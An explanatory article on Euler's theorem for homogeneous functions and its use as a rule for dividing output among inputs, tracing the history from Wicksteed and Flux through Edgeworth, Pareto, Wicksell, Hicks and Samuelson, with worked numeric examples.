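# Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions as a rule for dividing a total among its components

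## What does Euler's theorem say, and why is it true?

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions is a result in multivariable calculus about functions that scale in a regular way with their inputs. Leonhard Euler published it in 1755. It is most often applied to smooth functions whose value doubles when all their inputs double. The theorem equates the value of such a function with a sum of terms, one for each input. Because these terms add up to the whole, people outside mathematics have interpreted them as shares of it. Economists read them as the parts of a firm's output due to labour, land and capital, and game theorists read them as payoffs to the participants in a joint undertaking. Banks and insurers use them to divide up their risk capital, the money they hold against losses. Newman (2018) observes in *Euler's Theorem* that mathematics textbooks have tended to give the result less room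 than its importance to economists would justify.

These users all need to decide how much of a jointly produced total belongs to each component. *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property* (Ellerman, 2025) quotes the economist Frank Knight, who described the problem of distribution as "the division of this joint product" among the services and agents that co-operate in making it. Removing a component entirely is a poor test of its share, because a field with no labourer yields no wheat and a labourer with no field yields none either, so both would be credited with the entire harvest. The division based on Euler's theorem instead uses the effect of a tiny addition to one component while the others stay the same.

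### Homogeneous functions and gradients

Let the function $f(x)$ give the total when the components have amounts $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$, written $f_i(x)$, is the rate at which the total changes as $x_i$ alone changes. In *Institutionum Calculi Differentialis Part I*, Euler gave the rule students still learn for finding it, which is to treat every other variable as a constant and differentiate as usual. For $f(x, y) = x^2 y$, the partial derivatives are $2xy$ and $x^2$. At $(3, 5)$, the function equals 45 and the partial derivatives are 30 and 9.

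The gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, is the list of all the partial derivatives at a point. Here it is $(30, 9)$. The inner product of two lists of equal length is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product of the point $(3, 5)$ with its gradient is $3 \times 30 + 5 \times 9 = 135$. By Euler's theorem, this is three times the function's value at that point, 45.

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its variables by the same positive number $t$ multiplies its value by $t^k$:

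$$f(tx) = t^k f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } t > 0.$$

The function $x^2 y$ has degree three, because $(tx)^2(ty) = t^3 x^2 y$. When the degree is one, the total scales in proportion to the components, so doubling every component doubles the total. Economists say that a production function with this property has constant returns to scale. When the degree is zero, scaling all the inputs leaves the function's value unchanged. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives the example of a consumer who picks the best bundle of goods she can afford and whose purchases stay the same when all prices and her income double.

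Many functions, such as Osborne's example $x_1 + x_2^2$, have no degree. Doubling both variables takes this function's value at $(1, 0)$ from 1 to 2, which would require $2^k = 2$, and its value at $(0, 1)$ from 1 to 4, which would require $2^k = 4$. No $k$ satisfies both equations.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $f$ be differentiable, which rules out kinks, the points where a function has no single gradient. Euler's theorem states that $f$ is homogeneous of degree $k$ if and only if

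$$x_1 f_1(x) + x_2 f_2(x) + \dots + x_n f_n(x) = k f(x)$$

for every $x$. In the compact notation, $x \cdot \nabla f(x) = k f(x)$.

The proof computes in two ways how fast the total rises when all the amounts scale up together. It takes the equation that defines homogeneity, $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$, keeps $x$ fixed and differentiates both sides with respect to $t$. On the left, each amount $tx_i$ grows at the rate $x_i$ as $t$ rises, so by the chain rule the total grows at the rate $x_1 f_1(tx) + \dots + x_n f_n(tx)$. On the right, the derivative is $k t^{k-1} f(x)$. The two derivatives are equal for every positive $t$, and setting $t = 1$ gives the theorem.

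For the converse, suppose that the identity holds everywhere, fix $x$, and define

$$g(t) = t^{-k} f(tx) - f(x).$$

Its derivative is $t^{-k}\left[\sum_i x_i f_i(tx) - \tfrac{k}{t} f(tx)\right]$. At the point $tx$, the identity is $\sum_i t x_i f_i(tx) = k f(tx)$, and dividing by $t$ shows that the bracket is zero. So $g$ is constant, and since $g(1) = 0$, it is zero everywhere, which means $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$. This is Osborne's proof. Border (2000), in *Euler's Theorem for Homogeneous Functions*, proves the same result by solving a differential equation, and adds that the result extends to points where some amounts are zero as long as $f$ is continuous there.

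The converse requires the identity to hold for every $x$, because the terms may add up to the total at a single point by coincidence. For example, if $f(x) = x^2 + 1$, then $x f'(x) = 2x^2$. At $x = 1$ both $f(x)$ and $x f'(x)$ equal 2, as they would if $f$ had degree one, but at $x = 2$ $f(x)$ is 5 and $x f'(x)$ is 8.

Euler argued a little differently. He wrote the change in a function $V$ of $x$ and $y$ as $P\,dx + Q\,dy$, where $P$ and $Q$ are now called the partial derivatives, and then put $y = tx$. A function of $n$ "dimensions" (his word for the degree) becomes $x^n$ times some function of $t$ alone. Comparing the $dx$ terms in the two expressions for the change gives $P + Qt = nV/x$, and multiplying by $x$ gives $Px + Qy = nV$. He stated the result as a rule that replacing $dx$ with $x$ and $dy$ with $y$ in the differential gives the function times its number of dimensions. For example,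 $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ has degree one and differential $(x\,dx + y\,dy)/\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, and the replacement gives back $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. Euler extended the property to any number of variables and recommended it to readers as useful in integral calculus. Economists later interpreted the terms as shares.

### Degree one leaves no remainder

When $k = 1$ the factor on the right disappears:

$$f(x) = x_1 f_1(x) + \dots + x_n f_n(x).$$

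The Euler share of component $i$ is $x_i f_i(x)$, the amount of the component times the partial derivative of the total with respect to that amount. The shares sum to the total, a property called full allocation, or product exhaustion in production theory.

Take a workshop whose output depends on labour $L$ and capital $K$ through

$$f(L, K) = L^{2/3} K^{1/3}.$$

This is an instance of the Cobb–Douglas function, a product of powers that Border calls the economists' favourite homogeneous function. Its degree is the sum of the exponents, which is one here. With $L = 27$ and $K = 8$, output is $9 \times 2 = 18$.

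The partial derivative of output with respect to an input is what economists call its marginal product, the extra output per unit from a very small addition of that input. For labour it is $\tfrac{2}{3}(K/L)^{1/3} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$. For capital it is $\tfrac{1}{3}(L/K)^{2/3} = \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{9}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$. (A whole 28th unit of labour would add about 0.442, slightly less than 4/9, because the rate falls a little as labour grows while capital stands still.) The Euler shares are then

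$$27 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 12 \quad \text{and} \quad 8 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 6,$$

and 12 and 6 make 18.

Both marginal products in this example depend only on the ratio of labour to capital. Double the workshop, to 54 units of labour and 16 of capital, and they are still 4/9 and 3/4, while output rises to 36 and the shares to 24 and 12. Every function of degree one behaves this way. Differentiate $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$ with respect to $x_i$, where the main proof used $t$, and the result is $t f_i(tx) = t^k f_i(x)$, or

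$$f_i(tx) = t^{k-1} f_i(x).$$

So the partial derivatives of a homogeneous function of degree $k$ are homogeneous of degree $k - 1$. When $k = 1$, they have degree zero, so the gradient is constant along any ray from the origin.

The constant gradient explains why the theorem holds, which the short proof doesn't. If the workshop grows from nothing with labour and capital always in the ratio 27 to 8, labour adds output at 4/9 per unit and capital at 3/4 per unit, whatever the workshop's size. By full size, labour has added 12 and capital 6, which together make up the whole output. The final marginal products therefore value the early units correctly as well as the last ones. If the degree were one half, the rates would have been higher when the workshop was small, so pricing every unit at the final rates would account for only half of the output.

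There is also a picture. Draw output as the height of a surface above a floor whose two directions are labour and capital. The tangent plane at a point is the flat sheet that touches the surface there and has the same slope in every direction. At $(27, 8)$ its equation is

$$z = 18 + \tfrac{4}{9}(L - 27) + \tfrac{3}{4}(K - 8).$$

The tangent plane crosses the vertical axis at $L = K = 0$, where its height is $18 - 12 - 6 = 0$. In general, the plane's height above the origin is the total minus the sum of the Euler shares, which is the amount that a division by marginal products would leave over. For a function of degree one, this height is always zero, so every tangent plane passes through the origin.

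If doubling both inputs doubles the height, then the surface consists of straight lines running out from the origin, like a cone. One of those lines goes through the point of contact. The tangent plane contains every line tangent to the surface at that point, including this one, so it passes through the origin. This is a standard exercise in differential geometry. Tumarkin (2016), in *Differential Geometry III, Solutions 8 (Week 8)*, proves it for surfaces of the form $z = x\,\varphi(y/x)$, and for positive amounts every degree-one function of two variables has that form. The partial derivatives of such a function are $\varphi - (y/x)\varphi'$ and $\varphi'$. Multiplying the first by $x$ and the second by $y$ and adding the results cancels the terms in $\varphi'$ and leaves $x\,\varphi(y/x)$, the height of the surface.

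Smoothness alone would not have been enough. The function

$$f(L, K) = L + K + 1$$

is as smooth as a function can be, and both its partial derivatives equal 1 everywhere. At 27 and 8 the total is 36, but the Euler shares are 27 and 8, which make 35. The surface here is already flat, so it is its own tangent plane, and it crosses the vertical axis at height 1. That leftover unit is present even when there is no labour and no capital. A function whose degree is anything other than zero can't have such a unit, as Border notes, because scaling the origin by 2 leaves it where it is, so that $f(0) = 2^k f(0)$ and hence $f(0) = 0$.

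### The identity and the proposal to pay by it

One can accept the theorem without accepting that the Euler shares are what anyone is due. Full allocation shows that dividing the total according to marginal products is feasible, but many other divisions are feasible too. The Euler shares of the workshop's output, 12 and 6, add up to 18, but so do equal shares of 9 and 9. A split in proportion to the physical amounts of labour and capital, 27 to 8, would also leave no remainder, with about 13.9 going to labour and 4.1 to capital.

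In Osborne's economic reading of the theorem, a firm's total cost equals its total output if the price of each input, in units of output, is its marginal product. Calculus can't establish whether prices take those values, because that depends on markets. Ostroy and Song (2025), in *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler's Theorem in Games*, make a similar distinction. On their account, the marginal productivity theory of distribution "stipulates" that inputs receive their marginal products, and Euler's theorem supplies the consistency condition that these payments add up to the amount available. They also reason that, since production with constant returns is freely replicable, all of the output is attributable to the inputs. Replicability explains why nothing is left over, but by itself it doesn't explain why labour's part should be 12 rather than 9.

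A moral premise could supply the reason. Ellerman quotes one from Milton Friedman, "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces", and treats it as an interpretation that economists have added to the mathematics. Part of his case is that the same mathematics has an equivalent form. When a firm takes on more labour and keeps its costs as low as possible, it generally uses more of the other inputs too, so the change consists of extra output together with extra inputs used up. In this description, a unit of labour no longer seems to produce part of the output by itself. Both descriptions fit the same production function, so the function doesn't make the first one the right account of who produced what.

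The components can be indivisible participants in a cooperative game instead of divisible inputs such as hours and machines. In the simplest form that Serrano describes in *Cooperative Games* (2007), such a game consists of a finite set of participants and a number $v(S)$ for each coalition $S$, where a coalition is any non-empty group of participants. The number $v(S)$ is the total payoff that the members of $S$ can obtain on their own and divide among themselves as they like. Ostroy and Song treat the participants as the inputs and their joint gain as the output, so dividing that gain is the same kind of problem as dividing the workshop's 18 units, except that a participant is either in a coalition or out of it.

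## How did the theorem become a theory of how output is shared?

By the early 1890s several economists were using marginal products to explain wages and interest. In 1894 Philip Wicksteed, a Unitarian minister in London, asked whether payments equal to marginal products would add up to total output, and he answered it apparently without knowing Euler's theorem. In his introduction to Wicksteed's *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1933), Lionel Robbins writes that marginal productivity theory was "in the air" at the time, but he treats the adding-up claim as Wicksteed's own.

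Wicksteed, in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution*, complained that economists had a separate law for each kind of income. They derived rent from the fertility of land, a physical fact, and interest from how people value future goods relative to present ones, a state of mind. Nobody could add two such quantities, subtract the sum from the product and check whether the remainder matched labour's share under the theory of wages.

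Some theories avoided the problem by making one share a residual, and Wicksteed thought little of them. The usual law of rent gave the landlord whatever remained after wages and other charges. Francis Walker, an American economist, then gave labour whatever remained after rent and the same other charges. With $S$ for the product, $s$ for the other charges, $x$ for wages and $y$ for rent, this comes to

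$$x = S - s - y \quad \text{and} \quad y = S - s - x,$$

which is one equation written twice. It fixes the sum of wages and rent and leaves each of them undetermined.

### One law for every factor

Wicksteed's remedy came from the theory of value he had learned from the economist W. S. Jevons. In that theory, the price of a good depends on how much satisfaction people would gain or lose from having slightly more or less of it. Wicksteed applied the same reasoning to the factors of production, his name for the inputs. If $P$ is the product and $K$ is the amount of a factor, each unit of the factor receives its marginal product, $dP/dK$, so the factor's total share is the Euler share, $K \cdot dP/dK$.

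Wicksteed wrote that the owner of a factor can insist on what it adds to the product "by threat of withdrawal". An employer keeps hiring as long as the last worker adds at least his wage to the product. A worker who demands more than he adds loses the job, and one who is offered less can go to another employer who would gain by hiring him. So Wicksteed's argument is about bargaining and doesn't depend on a moral premise like Friedman's.

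The threat concerns one unit at a time. If all the labourers on a farm threatened to leave together, the entire harvest would be at stake. Wicksteed accepted that workers or landlords who combined might raise the price of the product by holding out for more, but his law assumes that they bargain separately. J. A. Hobson objected to marginal theory because withdrawing all the labour destroys the whole product. Edgeworth (1904), in *The Theory of Distribution*, compared him to "an objector substituting x wherever a mathematician had used dx".

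### The landlord's residual is a marginal product

Wicksteed's long proof starts from the theory of rent that his readers already accepted. A farmer has a fixed area of land and adds doses of "capital-plus-labour", a composite of everything other than land. After some point, each dose adds less than the one before, and the farmer stops when another dose would no longer pay for itself. Since all doses are alike, each earns the same rate as the last one, and the landlord takes what remains.

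Let $L$ be the land, $C$ the capital-plus-labour, $x = C/L$ the amount of capital-plus-labour on each acre, and $F(x)$ the product per acre. A unit of capital-plus-labour earns $F'(x)$, so the rent of an acre is

$$F(x) - xF'(x).$$

Wicksteed had to show that this remainder is also what one more acre would add. He did so by turning the experiment round, holding the capital-plus-labour fixed and adding doses of land. Let $z = L/C$ be the number of acres for each unit of capital-plus-labour. The product per unit of capital-plus-labour is then $\Phi(z) = zF(1/z)$, because each unit works $z$ acres and each acre yields $F(1/z)$. Differentiating gives

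$$\Phi'(z) = F(1/z) - \tfrac{1}{z}F'(1/z) = F(x) - xF'(x).$$

The total product is $P = C\,\Phi(L/C)$, so with $C$ fixed, an extra acre raises it at the rate $\Phi'(z)$. The landlord's residual per acre therefore equals the marginal product of land. Multiplying this rent per acre by $L$ and adding the share of capital-plus-labour, $C F'(x)$, gives the whole product, $L F(x)$.

The numbers from the previous section's workshop can also describe a farm that uses 27 units of capital-plus-labour on 8 acres to produce 18 units of output. Each acre yields $18/8 = 2.25$ and has $27/8$ units of capital-plus-labour on it. At 4/9 per unit, these earn $27/8 \times 4/9 = 1.5$, which leaves 0.75 as rent. This equals the marginal product of land, the second input, which is 3/4.

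The result changed how Wicksteed saw surplus. On the usual graph, the early doses of labour appear to produce more than their wage, and the excess looks like a fund that someone could draw on. But when land is the factor being added, the early acres also appear to produce more than their rent. Cutting back any one factor raises its return per unit because the others become more plentiful relative to it, but cutting them all back by the same proportion leaves the returns unchanged, since they depend only on the proportions between factors. Wicksteed called the belief in a general surplus an old fallacy of arguing "from any to all".

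### The short proof, and Flux's review

In the long proof, land and capital-plus-labour are the only two factors. Wicksteed's short proof allows any number of them. Suppose that increasing every factor by a small fraction $n$ increases the product by the same fraction:

$$P + nP = \Psi(A + nA,\; B + nB,\; C + nC, \dots).$$

For small $n$, the extra product $nP$ is the sum of what the separate additions contribute, namely $\frac{dP}{dA}\,nA$, $\frac{dP}{dB}\,nB$ and so on. Dividing by $n$ gives

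$$A\frac{dP}{dA} + B\frac{dP}{dB} + C\frac{dP}{dC} + \dots = P.$$

In the workshop, adding 1 per cent to both inputs means 0.27 more labour and 0.08 more capital. At the rates 4/9 and 3/4, these add 0.12 and 0.06 to output, for a total of 0.18, which is 1 per cent of 18.

The short proof requires the product to grow in proportion to the inputs only for small changes around the firm's current scale, which is less than full homogeneity, so it doesn't matter what would happen if the firm doubled in size. With this weaker assumption, the proof shows that the shares add up to the product at that scale, but perhaps at no other.

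Within months, Alfred Flux, a mathematician whom Alfred Marshall had drawn into economics at Cambridge, published *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws*, which cut the long proof to about a page. He noted that a product which scales in proportion with its factors is a homogeneous function of the first degree, so "Euler's equation" gives the result at once. He saw no need to dwell on proving something so well known. He thought Wicksteed deserved more credit for drawing attention to the problem than for the form of his solution. Groenewegen (2008) credits this review with introducing Euler's theorem into the discussion of distribution.

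Wicksteed's proof was laborious and did not use Euler's theorem. In *Jevons's One Great Disciple*, Flatau found copious notes for the proof by Wicksteed's mathematical assistant, John Bridge, in the archives of the London School of Economics, but no indication that Wicksteed knew of the theorem. When Wicksteed sent the essay to a correspondent named Pearson in May 1894, he worried that ignorance of his mathematical tools had led him into "wasteful and futile methods".

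Flux also disagreed about rent. He accepted that it equals the marginal product of land, but this description is equivalent to calling rent a surplus, so proving the first can't discredit the second. He still found it useful to call rent a surplus because a high return to land creates little or no new land, whereas people can change the supply of most other factors.

### Which product scales in proportion?

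Everything so far depends on proportional scaling. Wicksteed knew this, and wrote in his preface that the usual law of rent already assumes it and that stating the assumption mathematically makes economists notice how bold it is. The theory of rent treats an acre and a square mile as giving the same yield per acre when each acre receives the same capital-plus-labour. Whether the assumption also holds for a business depends on what its "product" means, and Wicksteed distinguished three meanings.

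The physical product is the wheat or the steel rails. If a farmer exactly repeats the conditions that produced one crop, he gets a second crop just like it. Wicksteed considered this a truism, provided that the list of factors is complete, with every kind of labour and land listed separately and ploughs, horses and tons of manure each counted in their own units. If doubling everything on the list fails to double the wheat, one can always conclude that the list omitted something. The truism still holds in that case, but the payments to the listed factors needn't add up to the wheat.

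A firm, however, divides the value of its wheat. Wicksteed called this value the commercial product and defined it broadly, as the "industrial vantage" that command of the goods confers. Its factors include some that play no part in growing wheat, such as travelling salesmen, notoriety and goodwill. He proposed measuring a newsman's goodwill by the number of families supplied. Doubling all these factors still might not double the firm's revenue, because the extra goods might not sell on the old terms.

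The social product, which is broader still, is the total satisfaction that production gives to the community, including customers. Customers and their wants count among its factors, so doubling every factor doubles them too and repeats the original conditions exactly. Proportional scaling therefore holds for the physical and social products but generally fails for the commercial product, whose division Wicksteed was trying to explain.

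He measured the failure by looking at revenue. Let an industry sell $x$ units at a price $f(x)$ that falls as $x$ rises. A monopolist's revenue is $x f(x)$, and a small increase $h$ in output adds

$$h f(x) + h x f'(x).$$

The first term is the price of the extra units. The second is negative, because the price drops a little on all the other units. Proportional scaling would require the first term alone. Now take a producer who makes one $q$th of the industry's output. He suffers the lower price only on his own $x/q$ units, so his revenue rises by

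$$h f(x) + h\,\frac{x}{q}\,f'(x),$$

and the second term shrinks towards zero as $q$ grows.

Suppose the price is $300 - x$, where $x$ is industry output, and the industry sells 100 units at 200 each. A monopolist earns 20,000, and an extra unit raises revenue at the rate of 100. If physical output scales in proportion to inputs, paying each input its marginal contribution to revenue takes $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$, which leaves half the revenue undivided. If fifty equal producers share the same output instead, each sells 2 units for a total of 400, and an extra unit raises its revenue at the rate of 198. Paying inputs by the same rule then takes 396 and leaves only 1 per cent of each producer's revenue.

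Ian Steedman's dictionary entry *Wicksteed, Philip Henry (1844–1927)* identifies the monopolist's expression as the marginal revenue formula, which Cournot already knew and which became part of the theory of imperfect competition some forty years later. Wicksteed used it to limit his claim. He concluded that payment by marginal efficiency uses up the product "sensibly or approximately" under ordinary competition, but he did not presume that it does so in industries concentrated in a few hands. He also mentioned factors that come only in large units, such as an enormous engine or a full year of a first-rate manager's time, for which it is hard to find out by trial what a small addition would be worth.

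### Edgeworth and Pareto

A few pages later Wicksteed was less careful. He wrote that his law, in its strict form, described how products are made up out of factors, and that it would hold on Robinson Crusoe's island or in an Indian village ruled by custom just as it does in competitive industry. Edgeworth, professor of political economy at Oxford, found a magnificence in this that reminded him of the youth of philosophy. He wrote that an ancient sage had called justice a perfect cube, and "rational conduct is a homogeneous function, adds the modern savant".

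The joke carried a serious objection. Technique determines how output depends on land and labour, whatever the market does, so a theory of how people bargain can't establish the form of the production function. Edgeworth thought that where payments match marginal products, it is because people have adjusted the quantities of the factors, and the function need not have any special form. The objection is unfair to Wicksteed's discussion of revenue, which confines the result to competitive firms, but it is a good one against the passage about Crusoe. There is no competition on the island, so the claim there rests entirely on the supposed truism about physical product.

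Edgeworth's other main argument concerned the employer. In his example, employers on a seal hunt hire assistants and pay them in seal. In a perfect market, an assistant's pay equals the units of service he supplies multiplied by the amount of seal that would just induce him to supply one more. The employer doesn't sell his hours. He works until the trouble of the last hour just balances what it brings him, but it doesn't follow that his whole income equals his hours multiplied by the marginal product of an hour.

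Edgeworth then treated the employer's entire work as a single unit, so that his marginal product becomes his removal contribution, the amount society would lose without him. The employer can't normally receive more than this, because his assistants would then do better by hunting alone or joining someone else, and competition would already have led them to leave. But Edgeworth could find no proof that the employer doesn't receive less. The pay of salaried managers offered a partial answer. If a manager earns what he adds, and an independent employer of similar ability earns about as much, then the law holds approximately for employers too.

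Edgeworth directed this argument at Enrico Barone and Léon Walras, who held that under full competition an entrepreneur makes neither gain nor loss after paying himself a normal salary. It also weakens Wicksteed's position. In his account, a speculator often buys out the other factors in advance at their estimated values, which may add up to more or less than the actual product. Wicksteed treated the difference as a reward for bearing risk and the share of "speculating ability", which might be negative. But if one factor's share absorbs every discrepancy, the accounts balance however much the other factors receive, so the balance is no evidence for the law.

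Vilfredo Pareto objected that the idea of a marginal product requires the factors to vary independently, which they may not do. If every labourer must have exactly one acre, for example, there is no such thing as the product of a little more labour on the same land. Edgeworth replied in a footnote that one can eliminate one of the two quantities and treat the other as independent. This is enough to determine how much of the pair an employer will hire, but it yields a single marginal product for labour and land together and does not determine how the labourer and the landlord should divide it.

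### What Wicksteed withdrew

Wicksteed (1906), in *Review of Pareto's Manuale di Economia Politica*, accepted Pareto's and Edgeworth's criticisms as just. He took from Pareto the principle that an economist who follows a change in one quantity very far must check the result against the changes that will probably accompany it in other quantities. Wicksteed wrote that Pareto had exposed fallacies in his own essay by applying this principle directly, and that Edgeworth had done the same by applying it implicitly.

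He went further in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910). In a footnote, he called the sixth section of the essay a "premature attempt" at the general problem, accepted that Edgeworth and Pareto had shown the solution to be wrong, and declared the section "formally withdrawn". He thereby withdrew the three senses of product, the argument about monopoly and the short proof, but not the long proof in the fifth section. The long proof shows only that the result follows from the assumptions behind the usual theory of rent, so it remains valid even if one rejects those assumptions.

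The 1910 book offers a replacement in which the marginal significance of each factor fixes only its claim relative to the others. The firm divides the expected value of the product by the sum of the claims to find the rate at which it can afford to pay them. If labour's claim is 10, capital's is 5 and the product is expected to be worth 18, the rate is $18/15 = 1.2$ and the payments are 12 and 6. Factors move if they could earn more elsewhere, until the rates in different firms and industries converge.

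Payments calculated this way exhaust the product whatever the form of the production function, because the last step scales them to fit. But they equal the Euler shares only when the claims already add up to the product. In the example, both factors receive a fifth more than their marginal products would give them. The later book's method of calculation guarantees that payments exhaust the product, which in the essay was a theorem about marginal products.

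Wicksteed also had a footnote added to copies of the essay that he circulated. It refers readers to the 1910 book for his mature views, "in complete dissociation from the hypothesis" that multiplying the factors multiplies the product in the same ratio. Robbins quotes this footnote in his foreword to the 1932 reprint of the essay, but denies that Wicksteed ever withdrew the proposition that payment by marginal efficiency exactly distributes the product. Robbins thought Wicksteed had become dissatisfied only with his demonstration of it.

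The evidence for this is mixed. In his introduction to the later book, Robbins points to a 1905 lecture syllabus in which Wicksteed still used the essay's general formula after the criticisms had appeared. But the syllabus predates both the 1906 concession and the 1910 withdrawal, and the formula for one factor's share doesn't imply that all the shares add up to the total product. The syllabus therefore supports the view that Wicksteed still believed in marginal productivity in 1905, but is much weaker evidence about the adding-up claim. Steedman reports that the meaning of the apparent withdrawal is still disputed.

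Robbins thought that the proposition was true but its proof incomplete. He thought John Hicks had recently shown that a "very trifling modification" would make the proof watertight. This modification, which Knut Wicksell had also worked on, replaces the assumption that output scales in proportion to inputs at every size with a condition on the size at which competitive firms come to operate.

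## Do marginal payments use up the output when returns to scale are not constant?

Hicks's modification deals with a numerical failure that appears as soon as the production function has a degree other than one. Keep the workshop's 27 units of labour and 8 of capital, but let output be

$$f(L, K) = (LK)^{2/3}.$$

The degree is now 4/3 and output is $216^{2/3} = 36$. The marginal products are 8/9 for labour and 3 for capital, so each input's Euler share is 24. The shares total 48, a third more than the workshop makes. If output is $(LK)^{1/3}$ instead, the degree is 2/3 and the workshop makes 6 units. The marginal products are then 2/27 for labour and 1/4 for capital, so each share is 2. The shares total 4, leaving 2 units undistributed.

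A function of degree above one has increasing returns to scale, since doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, and a function of degree below one has decreasing returns. Knut Wicksell's *Lectures On Political Economy*, first published in Swedish in 1901, considered what would happen to firms in these two cases. Under increasing returns, the entrepreneur, who hires the inputs and keeps the remainder, makes a loss, and a larger firm can always offer better terms than a smaller one. Eight workshops like the one that makes 36 units would produce 288 separately and 576 if they merged. Under decreasing returns, the entrepreneur earns a profit just for being an entrepreneur, so everybody wants to become one and firms break up. If the workshop that makes 6 units splits into eight equal parts, the parts produce 12 in total.

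HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* presents Wicksell's argument as a choice between being an owner and being an employee. The owner of the 8 units of capital can hire out the capital at its marginal product, or hire the labour at its marginal product and keep the rest of the output. With increasing returns, hiring out the capital brings 24 and running the workshop brings only 12. With decreasing returns, hiring out brings 2 and running the workshop brings 4. So whenever marginal payments don't add up to the output, someone has a reason to change the size of the firm or their role in it, and Wicksell based his answer on this incentive.

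### The elasticity of scale

Few firms have the same degree at every size. Wicksell thought that returns usually improve up to some scale and then worsen, because a larger firm has to fetch its materials from further away and sell over a wider area. Describing such a firm takes a local version of the degree. The elasticity of scale at $x$ is the percentage by which output rises when every input rises by 1 per cent, for very small changes:

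$$e(x) = \frac{1}{f(x)}\,\frac{d}{dt} f(tx)\Big|_{t=1} = \frac{\sum_i x_i f_i(x)}{f(x)}.$$

The second equality follows from the chain rule, as in the proof of Euler's theorem. Marginal payments therefore equal $e(x)$ times output, whether or not the function is homogeneous. Euler's theorem covers the case where $e(x)$ is constant.

A firm with a single input and the production function $f(x) = x^2/(1 + x^2)$ has a marginal product of $2x/(1+x^2)^2$. Its elasticity of scale is $2/(1+x^2)$, which falls as $x$ grows.

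| Input | Output | Marginal product | Marginal payment | Elasticity of scale | Output per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The payment equals the output at $x = 1$, which is also where output per unit of input is highest. The two points coincide because the derivative of $f(x)/x$ is $(x f'(x) - f(x))/x^2$, which is zero exactly where $x f'(x) = f(x)$. For a firm that buys its input at a given price, cost per unit of output is lowest where output per unit of input is highest, so marginal payments use up the output at the size that minimizes unit cost.

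### How competition selects the size

Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, gave a short proof of this for any number of inputs. Let a firm use amounts $a, b, \dots$ of inputs with prices $p_a, p_b, \dots$ to make $x$ units of output, which it sells at price $p$. Its unit cost is

$$c = \frac{a p_a + b p_b + \dots}{x}.$$

At the minimum, a small change in $a$ leaves $c$ unchanged, so

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial a} = \frac{p_a}{x} - \frac{c}{x}\frac{\partial x}{\partial a} = 0, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p_a = c\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}.$$

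The same holds for the other inputs. Hicks then adds that competition makes unit cost equal to the selling price. Every input therefore earns the value of its marginal product, $p\,\partial x/\partial a$, and since total cost equals revenue, dividing both by $p$ gives

$$x = a\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a} + b\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial b} + \dots$$

Hicks never assumes constant returns. He credits the solution to Léon Walras, who stated it "in so crabbed and obscure a manner" that only readers who already knew the answer could find it, and to Wicksell, who made it intelligible. According to Hicks, Wicksteed thought the unit cost curve had to be a horizontal line, when it only needs a lowest point, around which it is nearly flat. This is a little unfair to Wicksteed, because his short proof required proportional scaling only for small changes. But he had no explanation for why a firm would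 operate at a size where such scaling holds.

The reason is that new firms can enter. Suppose that a unit of input costs 0.16 units of output. A firm with the production function above then uses 2 units of input, makes 0.8 units of output and keeps 0.48 after paying for the input. A newcomer who hires one unit can make 0.5, so he can pay far more than 0.16 for it. As newcomers bid up the price of the input, the existing firms shrink. When the price reaches 0.5, each firm uses one unit and has nothing left after paying for it. An industry with 100 units of input then consists of 100 firms making 50 units of output. Doubling the industry's input doubles the number of firms and the output. The industry therefore has constant returns to scale, although each firm has them only at the size it chooses.

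### An identity or a condition of equilibrium

Marginal payments can therefore add up to the output for two different reasons. Under constant returns they add up at every size because of the technology, however the firm behaves, whereas in Wicksell's and Hicks's argument they add up at one size because competition has eliminated profit. Samuelson (1997), in *Fundamentos da Análise Econômica*, the Portuguese edition of his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), warns against confusing the two cases, since the equation looks the same in both. He writes Euler's theorem with an identity sign and the competitive result with an ordinary equals sign, because the competitive result holds at only one level of output.

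Samuelson also objected to how some economists derived the zero-profit result. They argued that profit must be zero because a firm sets its output where price equals marginal cost and also minimises its unit cost. But a firm that minimises the cost of whatever output it makes need not choose the output with the lowest unit cost. When input costs 0.16 per unit, unit cost is lowest at one unit of input, where profit is 0.34, but the firm earns a profit of 0.48 by using two. Flatau (2020), in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, makes the same complaint about Hicks, who mostly ignored the difficulty.

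The complaint is right about a firm confined to one workshop, but an owner who can open a second would put one unit of input in each, make 1.0 in total and keep 0.68. Wicksell allowed for this when he wrote that established entrepreneurs might each set up more than one concern. The minimum-cost condition therefore depends on an existing or new firm being able to copy the best workshop.

Samuelson's derivation starts from the absence of profit. A competitive firm that maximises profit pays each input the value of its marginal product. If entry has also brought revenue down to total cost, these payments use up the revenue, and it follows that the firm produces at minimum unit cost. He concluded that homogeneity is neither necessary nor sufficient for exhausting the product. The firm with one unit of input shows that it isn't necessary. To see why it isn't sufficient, suppose that the original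 workshop, which has constant returns and makes 18 units, pays £18 in total for its inputs and sells its output for £1.50 a unit. Revenue is £27, so £9 remains, even though the physical marginal products still add up to all 18 units. The inputs are earning less than the value of what they add. This can't last under pure competition because, as Samuelson points out, a firm with constant returns and a price above marginal cost would gain by expanding without limit. His claim is therefore about what firms actually pay, and it doesn't contradict Euler's identity.

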